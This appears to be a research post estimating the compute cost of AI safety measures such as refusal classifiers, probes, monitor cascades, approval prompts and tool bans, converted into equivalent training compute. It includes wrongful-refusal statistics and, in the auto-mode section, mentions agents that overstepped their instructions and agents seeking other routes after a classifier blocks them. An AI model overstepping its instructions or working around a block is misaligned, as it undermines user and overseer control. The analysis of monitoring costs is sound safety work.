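Multiplying the two published figures, 3.5% and 23.7%, gives a final overhead of about 0.8% of the guarded model's compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it at roughly 1%. The two results agree, but perhaps partly by luck, because the figures involve different guarded models. The 23.7% applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The previous system on the 2026 scale guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and used a smaller output classifier, the newest system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic states its 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. Overhead is a fraction of the guarded model's compute,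 so the same check has half the overhead on a model that uses twice as much compute.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also retrained a copy of the guarded model's last layer as a classifier, which shares all the earlier layers with the original. It detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate model with 25% of the guarded model's compute, while the probes did about as well as separate models with 2% to 9%. The paper gives illustrative overheads of 4.25% for the retrained layer and 0.1% for a probe, because the real figures would reveal details of the model's design. None of these classifiers had yet been tested against attacks designed to defeat them, so the comparison may not hold against such attacks.

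Google's experience with its Gemini models supports the same conclusion. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) warns that monitoring every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost of inference. The paper's probes for cyber misuse cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made fewer weighted errors, although the margins of error overlap.

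The one-fiftieth cost figure may not come from the best setting, in which the probe sent about 8% of queries to Flash. Running Flash on 8% of queries, if they are of average length, should cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them. Unless the queries sent to Flash were unusually short, the one-fiftieth figure must come from a setting that sent fewer.

OpenAI uses a reasoning model to review content against written safety policies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that this safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. Because the 16% is a share of the total, k is as high as 1/(1 − 0.16), or 1.19, if the total means the compute for serving the product. OpenAI keeps the share down by using small classifiers to choose what the reasoning model reviews. It often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts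 them as it learns about the risks, so 1.19 may apply only to a product's first weeks.

### What the same compute would have bought

An extra refusal check doesn't change the quality of the answers, so its training-compute equivalent measures only how much the answers would have improved if the model had used the same compute for longer reasoning.

| Check | k | Capability loss, from s = 2 to s = 1 (arithmetic) |
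|---|---|---|
| Monitor as large as the guarded model | 2 | 1.41–2 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 1.237 | 1.11–1.24 |
| OpenAI, highest share reported | 1.19 | 1.09–1.19 |
| One retrained layer (illustrative) | 1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 1.01 | 1.005–1.01 |

The overhead of the 2025 classifiers is therefore equivalent to between 11% and 24% of a training run, and that of their successor to at most 1%. At the cautious value of s = 1.2, the 2025 figure is 19%. If each OOM of inference saved requires 1 to 2 OOM of additional training, offsetting the 2025 overhead by retraining would multiply training compute by 1.24 to 1.53. Because the overhead is so small, the exchange rate only has to hold over a tenth of an OOM.

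Queries with long prompts complicate the conversion, because the exchange rates come mostly from tests with short questions, where nearly all the compute goes to writing. In the 2025 traffic, nearly all of it went to reading. A competitor gains nothing by reading the same prompt for 24% longer, so it would put the spare compute into writing. If a written token again costs five times as much as a read one, 23.7% of the bill pays for about 1,060 more tokens of reasoning on top of the original 607, or 2.7 times as much writing. Converting 2.7 instead of 1.237 gives a capability loss of 1.7 to 2.7. For the 1% system, the same steps give about 45 more tokens and a capability loss of 1.04 to 1.07.

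The higher figures are right only if the extra reasoning would have improved the answers. It wouldn't help someone who pastes in a long document and asks for a date from it. For a hard question about a large codebase, the loss could be well above the table's range. This complication mostly disappears for models that already write many thousands of tokens per query, because most of the compute then goes to writing.

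### Checking only some queries

A cascade lowers the average cost by running the expensive check on few queries, and the same approach could make far more expensive checks affordable. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) addresses the common objection that competitors will undercut any company with a large alignment tax, which assumes that the company pays the tax on every action. If the company instead pays 100 times the original cost on only the 0.1% of actions that could lead to a catastrophe, its average cost is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099 times the original, an increase of about 10%.

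But the 0.1% has to be a share of compute, not just of actions. Critical work, such as developing a new AI model, may well involve longer tasks than average. If the critical 0.1% of actions already used 1% of the compute, using a hundred times as much compute on them would nearly double the total.

The screen that picks out critical actions must also raise very few false alarms. If it catches every critical action but also flags 0.9% of actions by mistake, it sends 1% of actions to the hundredfold treatment, and total compute again nearly doubles. At the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe passes on, the total would be 6.4 times the original. Anthropic can tolerate so many false alarms because its full classifier uses much less compute than the model it guards.

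According to a comment in the discussion of *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, existing classifiers mainly refuse directly hazardous requests, while the proposal is about tasks where mistakes matter, such as work on a company's production database. Requests for such work can be completely innocent.

Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is an example of selecting which actions to check by their consequences. A classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, skip the classifier. Edits inside the user's project also skip it, because the user can review them through version control. Every other action goes to a model that answers yes or no in a single token, and the model reasons at length only about the actions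 it flags. Both steps use the same prompt except for the last instruction, so the second step can reuse most of the processing from the first.

The classifier also reads less than the agent, because Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool results from the transcript. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says only that the mode may have a small effect on tokens, cost and latency, so it gives no value of k to convert into training compute.

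When the cost varies this much between queries, the result depends on whether the costs are averaged before or after conversion. In Gooen's example, converting the average cost gives 1.099^(1/s), while averaging the converted costs gives 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100^(1/s).

| s | Converting the average cost | Averaging the converted costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| 1.5 | 1.065 | 1.021 |
| 2 | 1.048 | 1.009 |

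At s = 2 the first method makes the loss look five times as large. The reason is that a square root shrinks 100 to 10 but hardly shrinks 1.099 at all. (For s below 1, the difference goes the other way.)

Converting the average is right when the developer draws on one pool of compute for all queries. The hundredfold checks then use compute that would otherwise have gone to slightly longer reasoning on every query, so each query loses about 9% of its compute. Most companies that sell access to a model work this way because they care about the total bill.

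Averaging the converted costs is right when every action has its own fixed compute budget, for example because of a time limit. Then 99.9% of actions lose nothing, and the other 0.1% have to fit both the check and the work into the usual compute. At s = 2, those actions go as badly as if the developer had trained the model with a tenth of the compute. The average of 1.009 is correct but not very useful, because the loss is entirely in the actions where mistakes matter most. It also depends on the exchange rate holding over two OOM, the upper end of the range Villalobos and Atkinson expected for most techniques, whereas the pooled version depends on it holding over only 0.04 OOM.

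The choice of method doesn't matter for Anthropic's newest classifiers. If the 1% overhead falls entirely on the 5.5% of traffic that reaches the full classifier, k is about 1.18 for those queries and 1 for the rest, and both methods give 1.005 at s = 2.

### Wrongly refused queries

A check also blocks some harmless queries. Giving the guarded model more inference compute doesn't fix this, because the classifier can block an answer however long the model reasons. A developer could offset the refusals in an average score by improving the model's other answers, but that doesn't help the users who were refused. The refusal rate should therefore be reported alongside the compute figure as a separate number. The 2025 system added 23.7% to compute and had a refusal rate of 0.38%, or 3,800 refusals per million queries. The 2026 system added about 1% and had a refusal rate of 0.05%, or 500 per million.

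The 0.38% is the increase over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it is based on about 19 extra refusals. The classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same method with rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. An early prototype, designed primarily for robustness, refused about 44%.

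Anthropic describes the fall in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the previous generation a refusal rate of 0.073%, which suggests a smaller drop of about a third. The newest system refuses slightly more often than the cascade before it (0.050% against 0.036%), so part of the eightfold saving in compute came with more refusals. All these rates count every blocked query, including any that should have been blocked.

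Refusals also affect some users more than others. Kramár and colleagues tested their classifiers on two kinds of harmless requests, ordinary ones and ones about computer security. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of the ordinary requests but 14% of the security ones. The probe they chose for most of their experiments wrongly flagged 0.7% and 6.7%, respectively. A security professional could therefore find a service hard to use even if its average refusal rate was well below 1%.

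To set a threshold, developers have to decide how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues weighted wrongly flagging an ordinary request 25 times as heavily as wrongly flagging a security request, and 10 times as heavily as missing a harmful one. Developers can't derive these weights from an exchange rate between training and inference compute.

Using more compute for the check can lower the refusal rate. In auto mode, the one-token filter wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding a reasoning step for flagged actions lowers that to 0.4%. The reasoning step also clears some actions that should be blocked. In 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%.

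For an agent, part of the harm from a wrong refusal is extra compute. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. If a retry takes as much compute as an average action, false alarms add 0.4% to the agent's compute, or would add 8.5% with the filter alone. Then k would be at least 1.004, or 1.085 with the filter alone, before counting the classifier's own compute.

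Even with retries, the system stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, a session of only harmless actions would reach 20 refusals after about 235 actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%.

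## The cost of restricting tool use

A tool is a program that a model can call, such as a code interpreter, a search engine or a file system. Because tools let a model act as well as write, a cautious developer may remove one or limit when the model can use it. The model may then compensate with more reasoning, which gives a finite k. It may have to wait for a person to approve each use, which takes time and attention but little compute. Or it may no longer be able to do the task, so no k exists and the developer should report the lost tasks instead. A single restriction can have all three effects on different queries.

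### Waiting for approval

Suppose an agent makes 300 tool calls in a session, 15 of them need approval, and each approval takes two minutes. The session lasts half an hour longer and someone has to read 15 requests, but the model does the same work. A compute multiple leaves out both the delay and the reviewer's time, just as it leaves out the delay from longer reasoning.

Approval can still add compute indirectly. Providers store the intermediate results of a conversation for a limited time so that the model doesn't have to reprocess all of it at every step. If these results expire during each of five evenly spaced approvals in a 200,000-token session, the model has to reread an average of about 100,000 tokens each time. It then processes about 700,000 tokens instead of 200,000, which makes k about 3.5. If the provider keeps the results, k stays at 1.

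A slow reviewer can also waste work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a flagged run stops if staff can't clear the flag in time. If 2% of runs stopped halfway and had to start again, k would rise by 0.01, but staff time would have to be counted separately.

### Measuring how much reasoning replaces a tool

To find k, a developer has to run the same model with and without the tool at several reasoning budgets, draw accuracy against compute for each, and compare the two curves at an accuracy that both reach. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shows a way to draw such a curve that takes little compute. It uses six models' finished answers to calculate how accurate they would have been with limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. However, a model that knew its limit in advance would probably do better than this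 method suggests.

The compute used with the tool has to include the text the tool returns, because the model reads it. Suppose a model reaches 70% by writing 3,000 tokens and reading 1,000 tokens of program output, but needs 12,000 tokens to reach 70% without the tool. Then k is 12,000/4,000, or 3, and the capability loss is a factor of 1.73 at s = 2 and 3 at s = 1. Leaving out the returned text would give k = 4 and a loss of 2 at s = 2 and 4 at s = 1.

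The tool's own compute also counts, but a short program uses very little. A processor core that does 10^11 operations a second does 1.5 × 10^12 in 15 seconds, about 0.2% of what a model with 100 billion active parameters uses on 4,000 tokens. A tool that calls a second language model could use far more.

*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) comes closest to the full measurement, plotting accuracy against token budget on AIME problems. At small budgets, code-using models trained by one method did no better than plain written reasoning. Models trained by another method reached about the same accuracy as the first with 40–50% fewer tokens. The overhead of removing a tool therefore depends heavily on how well the developer taught the model to use it. But the paper compares differently trained models, so it doesn't give k for any one of them.

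### The same models with and without code

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 329 combinatorial puzzles, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. The models had to produce a valid solution or correctly state that none existed. In one condition they could only reason, while in the other they could also run Python programs, including general-purpose puzzle solvers, for up to eight rounds.

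The table shows five of the models. Each of the last three columns gives the average token count without code divided by the count with code.

| Model | Accuracy without and with code | All tokens (arithmetic) | Newly processed tokens (arithmetic) | Written tokens (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9%, 80.9% | 0.90 | 1.10 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6%, 77.5% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 3.7 |
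| Grok 4.20 | 58.1%, 66.6% | 0.97 | 1.31 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.4%, 66.3% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5%, 41.3% | 0.74 | 1.02 | 2.6 |

The three ratios differ widely because each round of tool use sends the whole conversation back to the model. The count of all tokens includes that repeated text every time. The count of newly processed tokens excludes text the provider had cached, so it comes closest to measuring compute. The logs show no cached tokens for Claude or Qwen, so better caching would raise their ratios. The count of written tokens excludes everything the model reads, so it greatly overstates how much compute the tool saves.

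Four of the five ratios in the compute column aren't values of k, because accuracy was much lower without code. Only DeepSeek's two scores are close enough to compare directly. Its k is about 1.02, which gives a capability loss of 1–2%, but the small loss seems to reflect poor use of the tool. On an easier set of puzzles, the same model scored 82.7% without code and only 71.8% with it.

For GPT-5.5, k depends on how many more puzzles it would have solved without code if it had reasoned for longer. It solved 46 more puzzles with code than without, and 55 of its failures without code occurred because it hit the 16,384-token limit. If those 55 runs had used 50,000 tokens each and 46 of them had succeeded, the two accuracies would match, k would be about 1.7, and the capability loss would be 1.3 to 1.7. If none had succeeded, there would be no k at 80.9% accuracy. Pati and colleagues ran each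 model at a single reasoning setting, so we can't tell from their data which case is closer to the truth.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain in the study, from 18.5% to 70.5% with code, but its baseline was unusual because it ran without extended thinking. Pati and colleagues conclude that tools and reasoning can partly replace each other. A developer who removed the tool would presumably turn thinking on and lose less than 52 percentage points.

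A developer could also limit the number of tool calls. To estimate the effect, Pati and colleagues cut the recorded runs short after four rounds, which lowered GPT-5.5's score from 80.9% to 63.2%. That is below its score with no tool, so the estimate must exaggerate the loss. The model was not told about the limit. If it had been, it might have used its early rounds differently or skipped the tool.

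Results on other tasks are just as mixed. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) compares three models on mathematics:

- Without tools, Qwen3-Coder used about 1.75 times the reasoning tokens and scored 10.5 points lower, so its k is above 1.75, if it has one.
- The general-purpose Qwen3 model used 1.45 times the tokens but scored 4.1 points higher, so its k is below 1.45.
- OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used 1.04 times the tokens and scored 4 points lower.

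(These limits count only reasoning tokens, so they ignore the text that the tools returned.)

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about images. Tools did not reliably save tokens or consistently let the agents solve more problems. For tasks like these, banning tools may require no extra compute.

### When no amount of reasoning is enough

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) built a task that gets steadily longer without needing any new knowledge. A hidden formula combines many small terms. The model sees the terms found so far and 32 examples of the formula's inputs and outputs, and has to pick the next term from 220 possibilities. This requires working out what all the known terms contribute to each example. Koplow et al. tested two leading models, both at high reasoning effort.

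| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol without code | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Claude Opus 4.8 without code | Claude Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| 127 | 3/100 | 50/50 | 3/100 | 49/50 |
| 255 | 1/100 | 44/50 | 0/100 | 49/50 |

(Four of GPT-5.6 Sol's six failures at 255 terms were server errors.)

A ban on running code would therefore have a finite k for GPT-5.6 Sol at 15 terms but no finite k at 255, at least at this reasoning setting. Repeated sampling would help only if something could recognise the correct answer, and checking an answer takes the same calculation that the model gets wrong. At 127 terms, where each attempt has a 3% chance of being correct, about 98 independent attempts would include a correct answer 95% of the time, but it would still have to be identified. With a perfect checker, the model could instead try all 220 possibilities.

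Token counts alone would not show the failure. Koplow and colleagues also tested small Qwen models, and at 31 terms each model's total tokens with and without code differed by at most about 35%. The ratio of these counts gives a k not far from 1, yet the reasoning versions of these models did well with code and no better than chance without it.

Taking the tool away partway through a task was no less harmful to accuracy. After a successful step at 31 terms, the researchers left the working program and its output in the conversation, stopped the model from running anything further, and gave it the next step. Accuracy was at most 0.4%, even with three chances to revise.

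Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, explain why the overhead can grow without limit. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, and so does one that checks a hundred million. A model that writes out each check needs tokens in proportion to the number of checks. At 10 tokens per check, ten million checks take 100 million tokens. If the solution with code takes 1,000 tokens in total, k is 100,000. The formula would convert this into a capability loss of 316 to 100,000, but that result means little because nobody has measured an exchange rate over five orders of magnitude.

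Their proof compares the same method with and without a tool, whereas k allows any method that gets the same accuracy. A model that spots a formula for the answer needn't check ten million numbers. To test how often other methods make up for the lack of a tool in practice, Lin and Xu gave text-only and code-using versions of an 8-billion-parameter model 256 attempts at each of 512 hard mathematics problems. On 15.4% of the problems, only the version with code ever succeeded, and on 1.8%, only the text-only version did. They had given extra training only to the version with code, so the tool may not account for the whole difference.

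Results like these should be reported with both k for the tasks the model can still do and the share of tasks it has lost. Combining the two into one multiple would require making up a k for the lost tasks. Some restrictions are too broad to measure even this way. For example, after a 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code.

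Search and file access differ from code because they supply information that the model may not have. Lin and Xu also prove that if the answer depends on a string of m random bits that only the tool can return, a model without the tool guesses correctly with probability 2^−m, however long it reasons. For a 32-bit string, that is one chance in 4.3 billion. No amount of training would help with a private file either. But a larger model remembers more public facts, so extra training can replace a search engine for those facts even where extra reasoning can't.

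### Converting a tool's benefit directly

The compute-equivalent gain handles such cases because it does not use k and s and compares scores with training compute directly. Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for a small model with a tool that beat a larger one without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain. Where no such pair existed, they sometimes interpolated. If multiplying training compute by R adds G points, an improvement of g points is equivalent to multiplying it by R^(g/G). For example, if ten times the training compute would add 20 points to GPT-5.5's score without code, its 14-point gain from code would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(14/20), or about 5.

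The figures for tool use come from models released between 2021 and 2023. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, could use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and one other tool. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, so on those questions the tools were equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. They gave no gain on translation. Letting a model look up similar passages in a large store of text was equivalent to anything from almost no extra training compute to 43 times as much, depending on the test.

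The figure of about 13 for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web, doesn't apply to a ban on browsing because it measures the gain from more training with the browser, not from having one. It comes from a comparison in which eight times as many human demonstrations helped more than making the model 13 times larger. Comparing WebGPT with GPT-3 without a browser gives a figure of more than 220, but in that comparison WebGPT also chose the best of several answers.

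A gain of this kind resembles the retraining cost, except that it allows each query to use more compute. GPT-3 has 26 times as many parameters as Toolformer, so it uses about 26 times the compute per token. The capability loss is a cut in training compute instead of an increase, and Davidson and colleagues note that the two differ in size if the tool's benefit changes with scale. They also consider the measure meaningless for tasks that no model can do without the tool.

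### Why removal is not the reverse of addition

Toolformer's developers added tools to a finished model with about 0.1% more training compute, so removing them would have roughly restored the original model. Developers now start training models to solve problems with tools at an earlier stage, and a model may come to rely on a tool in ways that its score doesn't reflect. Lin and Xu trained versions of their model to run code sooner when solving a problem. The average number of code rounds per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy didn't measurably change. By the usual measure, the tool is worth no more to the new versions than to the old one. Removing it would probably reduce the new versions' performance more, but Lin and Xu didn't test this.

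If the developer can retrain the model without the tool, the loss should be smaller. *AgentMath* (2025) trained code-using and text-only models separately. With 440 steps of reinforcement learning, the code-using model reached 76.2% on the 2024 AIME problems. The text-only model reached 68.7% after 1,600 steps, or 3.6 times as many, and still wrote 2,500 to 5,000 more tokens per answer. Steps are only a rough measure of compute, and reinforcement learning is only part of training, so the 3.6-fold ratio doesn't apply to total training compute.

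A developer planning to ban a tool permanently should compare the current model with one retrained to work without it. For an emergency switch-off, the developer should measure the current model's loss with the tool disabled, because there would be no time to retrain.

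## From cost per query to cost over a model's life

Retraining a model to work without a tool uses compute once, while keeping the old model and letting it reason for longer uses extra compute on every query. The better choice therefore depends on how much people will use the model before the developer replaces it. The same is true of any choice between a safety constraint on training and one on inference.

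The inference share, f, is the part of a model's lifetime compute that goes on inference rather than training. If a constraint multiplies inference compute by k and the developer changes nothing else, lifetime compute grows by a factor of

1 + f × (k − 1)

If a safety constraint multiplies inference compute by k, and inference would otherwise make up a fraction f of a model's lifetime compute, the constraint multiplies lifetime compute by 1 + f(k − 1). For k = 2, that is 1.1 if f is 0.1 and 1.9 if f is 0.9. We can estimate f from token counts alone, because processing a token takes three times as much compute in training as in inference, whatever the model's size. With P training tokens and Q inference tokens, f = Q/(3P + Q). So f is 0.25 if a model processes as many tokens in inference as in training, and 0.5 if it processes three times as many.

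### The larger model the overhead would have paid for

A developer without the overhead could have put the same compute into a larger model. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, worked out how much inference compute matches a given increase in size:

1. A model with N parameters uses 6NP operations in training and 2NQ in use.
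2. A model with M times the parameters, the same training data and the same number of tokens in use takes M × (6NP + 2NQ).
3. If the small model instead multiplies its inference compute by m, it takes 6NP + m × 2NQ.
4. Setting the two totals equal gives m = M + 3(P/Q)(M − 1).

The standalone M term accounts for the larger model's higher compute per query. The rest of the expression is the larger model's extra training compute divided by the total number of tokens it processes in use, so it shrinks as use grows.

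For a safety constraint we know the inference multiple and want the size. Putting k in place of m and solving for M gives M = 1 + (k − 1)/(1 + 3P/Q), which is the same as 1 + f(k − 1). At P = Q, the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers would have paid for a model about 6% larger. The table gives the same calculation for other amounts of use, including the three that Snell and colleagues tested. (All columns except the first are arithmetic.)

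| Tokens in use per training token | f | Extra model size for k = 1.237 | Extra model size for k = 2 | Inference multiple that matches a 14× larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.2% | 5% | 258 |
| 0.79 | 0.21 | 4.9% | 21% | 63 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 5.9% | 25% | 53 |
| 22 | 0.88 | 21% | 88% | 16 |

Snell and colleagues tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 test problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The model could use extra inference either to revise its answer repeatedly or to search among partial solutions with a verifier that scored each step. They sorted the problems into five groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts, and picked the best method for each group. This took as little as a quarter of the compute that best-of-n sampling needed. They then compared this model with one about 14 times larger that answered each problem once,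 giving both the same total compute.

On easy problems the small model did better, even under the heaviest use. On the hardest ones extra inference helped very little, and a larger model was a better use of compute. On problems of medium difficulty, the result depended on how heavily the model was used. A lightly used small model could multiply its inference by 258 before it had used as much compute as the larger model, but a heavily used one could do so only by 16. An overhead on hard questions should therefore be compared with a larger model, and an overhead on easy ones with more attempts or revisions.

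These results are now mostly of historical interest. The researchers had to fine-tune the model before it could revise its answers, and even then later revisions turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so it needed a way to pick the best answer from the sequence. The comparison also favours the small model, because the larger one got no extra inference and the totals leave out the compute used to judge each problem's difficulty.

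### Adapting to an expected overhead

A developer that knows about a constraint before training can do better than 1 + f(k − 1) by using more compute for training and less for inference. The size of the improvement depends on the best way to divide compute between training and inference.

Epoch AI illustrates the problem with a developer that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If one OOM of training replaces one of inference, it can move to 10 units of each and get the same performance for 20 units instead of 101. In general, total compute is lowest when no small swap saves anything. Cutting training by 1% requires about s% more inference, so at the best split the two amounts are equal, and training compute is s times inference compute. The inference share is then

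f = 1/(1 + s)

or 0.5 at s = 1, 0.4 at s = 1.5 and 0.33 at s = 2. This result assumes that the developer can foresee demand.

Snell and colleagues' results roughly fit this rule, though they tested a much larger change than the rule covers. At their two lighter loads, f is 0.05 and 0.21, below the best share, so the rule favours more inference. At the heaviest load, f is 0.88, above the best share, so the rule favours more training.

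The rule also shows how the total grows when a constraint arrives. This derivation is original to the conversion:

1. At a constant exchange rate, performance stays the same as long as T^s × I does, where T is training compute and I is useful inference compute.
2. With the overhead, only I/k is useful, so T^s × I has to grow by a factor of k.
3. The best split depends only on s, which hasn't changed, so T and I grow by the same factor g, and g^(1 + s) = k.
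4. Total compute therefore grows by g = k^(1/(1 + s)), which is k^f.

For k = 2 and f = 0.5, total compute rises by a factor of 1.41 with adaptation, instead of 1.5 without it. The developer uses 41% more compute for both training and inference, and half of all the inference compute goes to the constraint. Adaptation matters mainly for large overheads. At f = 0.5, it saves less than 1% of the total for k = 1.24 and a quarter for k = 5.

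The formula doesn't hold for every value of f, because f = 0.5 is the best split only when s = 1. When s = 2, the best split is f = 0.33. For a developer that starts there, k = 2 multiplies the total by 1.26 with adaptation and by 1.33 without it. A developer that learns of the constraint after training can't adapt this way.

### Smaller models trained for longer

The usual way to shift compute from inference to training is to make the model smaller. Sardana and colleagues looked for the number of parameters N and training tokens P that minimise 6NP + 2NQ at a fixed loss. Without inference (Q = 0), this problem has an exact solution, the Chinchilla one, but they had to solve it numerically when they included inference.

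"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" finds that a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model, and expects 2 trillion tokens of use, can save 17% of lifetime compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. To match a 30-billion-parameter model over 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28%. The paper assumes that demand depends on a model's quality and not its size, but notes that a smaller model answers faster and may attract more use.

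A constraint that doubles the tokens per query enters this calculation as a doubling of Q. Take the 7-billion-parameter model again. By the Chinchilla formula with more decimal places, it needs about 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP for training and 2.8 × 10^22 for its 2 trillion tokens of use, so f is one third. (These figures are calculated here, and they reproduce the 17% saving to within about a percentage point.)

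If the constraint raises use to 4 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the same model, lifetime compute rises by 33%. The best model for the new load has about 6 billion parameters and takes 10% more training compute, and using it limits the rise to 31%. The k^f formula predicts 26% because it assumes a constant exchange rate between training and inference compute. The rate isn't constant under overtraining, so a developer that can only adapt by overtraining saves much less compute than the formula predicts.

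The extra training compute a smaller model needs to match a larger one depends on which scaling law is right. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that more data kept helping throughout that range. They also found that a formula fitted only to ordinary amounts of data overstates the benefit of very long training. Refitting it to all their runs gave exponents of 0.18 for parameters and 0.24 for data. With those exponents, halving the size of a compute-optimal model without losing quality takes 1.13 times the training compute, and quartering it takes 1.8 times. The corrected Chinchilla exponents give 1.26 and 4.5 times. Overtraining therefore appears to need less extra compute under the newer fit, even though extra data helps less, because extra parameters also help less. None of their fits described the longest runs of the smallest model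 well, so it is still unclear which scaling law is right.

Repeated sampling gives developers another reason to train small models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* optimizes model size, training data and number of samples together, under a fixed training budget and a separate fixed budget for each generated token. In one setting, the budget per token equals a single pass through a 70-billion-parameter model, which is enough to draw ten samples from a 7-billion-parameter model.

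Under both of its ways of modelling the problem, one based on loss and one on accuracy, the optimal model is far smaller and more overtrained than under Chinchilla scaling. New models trained in this range beat the Chinchilla-style ones, and the advantage survived fine-tuning, although overtrained models were harder to fine-tune. However, the experiments used very small models on simple tasks, and a problem counted as solved if any sample was correct. The case for a small model is weaker when there is no way to identify the correct sample.

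A developer that follows this advice has less room to adapt to a later constraint because its model is already small. A constraint that doubles the compute per sample also halves the number of samples the developer can generate with the same compute, which removes part of the reason for choosing a small model.

### Two safety measures on one scale

Suppose a developer can choose between two hypothetical measures that make its model equally safe. Measure A, a training restriction, requires 15% more training compute to reach the same ability. Measure B, a monitor, adds 24% to inference compute. Let f be inference's share of lifetime compute before either measure is added. Without adaptation, A increases lifetime compute by a fraction 0.15 × (1 − f) and B by 0.24 × f. The two are equal at f = 0.15/(0.15 + 0.24) ≈ 0.385.

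| f | A adds to lifetime compute | B adds to lifetime compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.27 | 11.0% | 6.5% |
| 0.385 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| 0.8 | 3.0% | 19.2% |

Below f = 0.385, B takes less compute. The monitor (B) therefore suits a model used by a small number of specialists, and the training restriction (A) suits a model behind a popular chat service. Adaptation changes the factors to 1.15^(1 − f) for A and 1.24^f for B, which moves the point where they are equal only slightly, to f = 0.394.

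If the developer can't add compute, the choice depends on the exchange rate instead. Under A, its model performs as if trained with 1.15 times less compute, and under B, as if trained with 1.24^(1/s) times less. These are equal at s = 1.54, and B reduces performance less at any higher s. This test is equivalent to the earlier one for a developer that has split its compute in the best way, because s = 1.54 implies f = 1/2.54, or 0.394 again. The two tests disagree only when the developer's actual split is some way from the best one.

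Epoch AI's formula for a whole fleet of models leads to the same conclusion. If doubling the number of running copies doubles output, then output is proportional to I × T^s. On a fixed stock of chips, A divides output by 1.15^s and B divides it by 1.24, so at s = 1 output falls by 13% with A and 19% with B. A training restriction affects every copy that runs, so it is easy to underestimate its full effect by looking only at the training bill.

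### Adopting several measures at once

If the developer adopts both A and B, the increases in lifetime compute add together because A and B apply to different stages. At f = 0.385, lifetime compute rises by 18.5% in total.

Two inference overheads can add or multiply. Suppose readable reasoning makes the text 1.5 times as long, and a monitor reads all of it at 23.7% of the model's compute per token. The longer text also increases the monitor's compute, so the combined k is 1.5 × 1.237, or 1.86. If the monitor reads only a fixed amount, such as the user's question, the overheads add, and k is 1.5 + 0.237, or 1.74. The overheads from a ban on tools and a rule about readable reasoning would also tend to multiply, since the model has to write out more steps without the tool and make all of them readable. But one constraint can also reduce another's overhead. A monitor might need less compute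 to check reasoning that is easy to follow, in which case multiplying overestimates k.

The factors for capability losses also multiply if the exchange rate is constant and both measures affect the same tasks. Measure A has a factor of 1.15, and measure B has a factor of 1.15 at s = 1.5, so together they are equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.33.

The loss from A is easy to count twice. Suppose researchers add the monitor to the model that A has already weakened, then measure how much inference compute it needs to match the original, unrestricted model. At s = 1.5, they would find a k of 1.24 × 1.15^1.5, or 1.53, because some of that compute makes up for the model's poorer training. Converting 1.53 back gives a capability loss of 1.33, which is the correct figure for both measures together. If they mistook 1.53 for the overhead of the monitor alone, they would multiply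 1.33 by 1.15 again for the training restriction and overstate the capability loss as 1.53.

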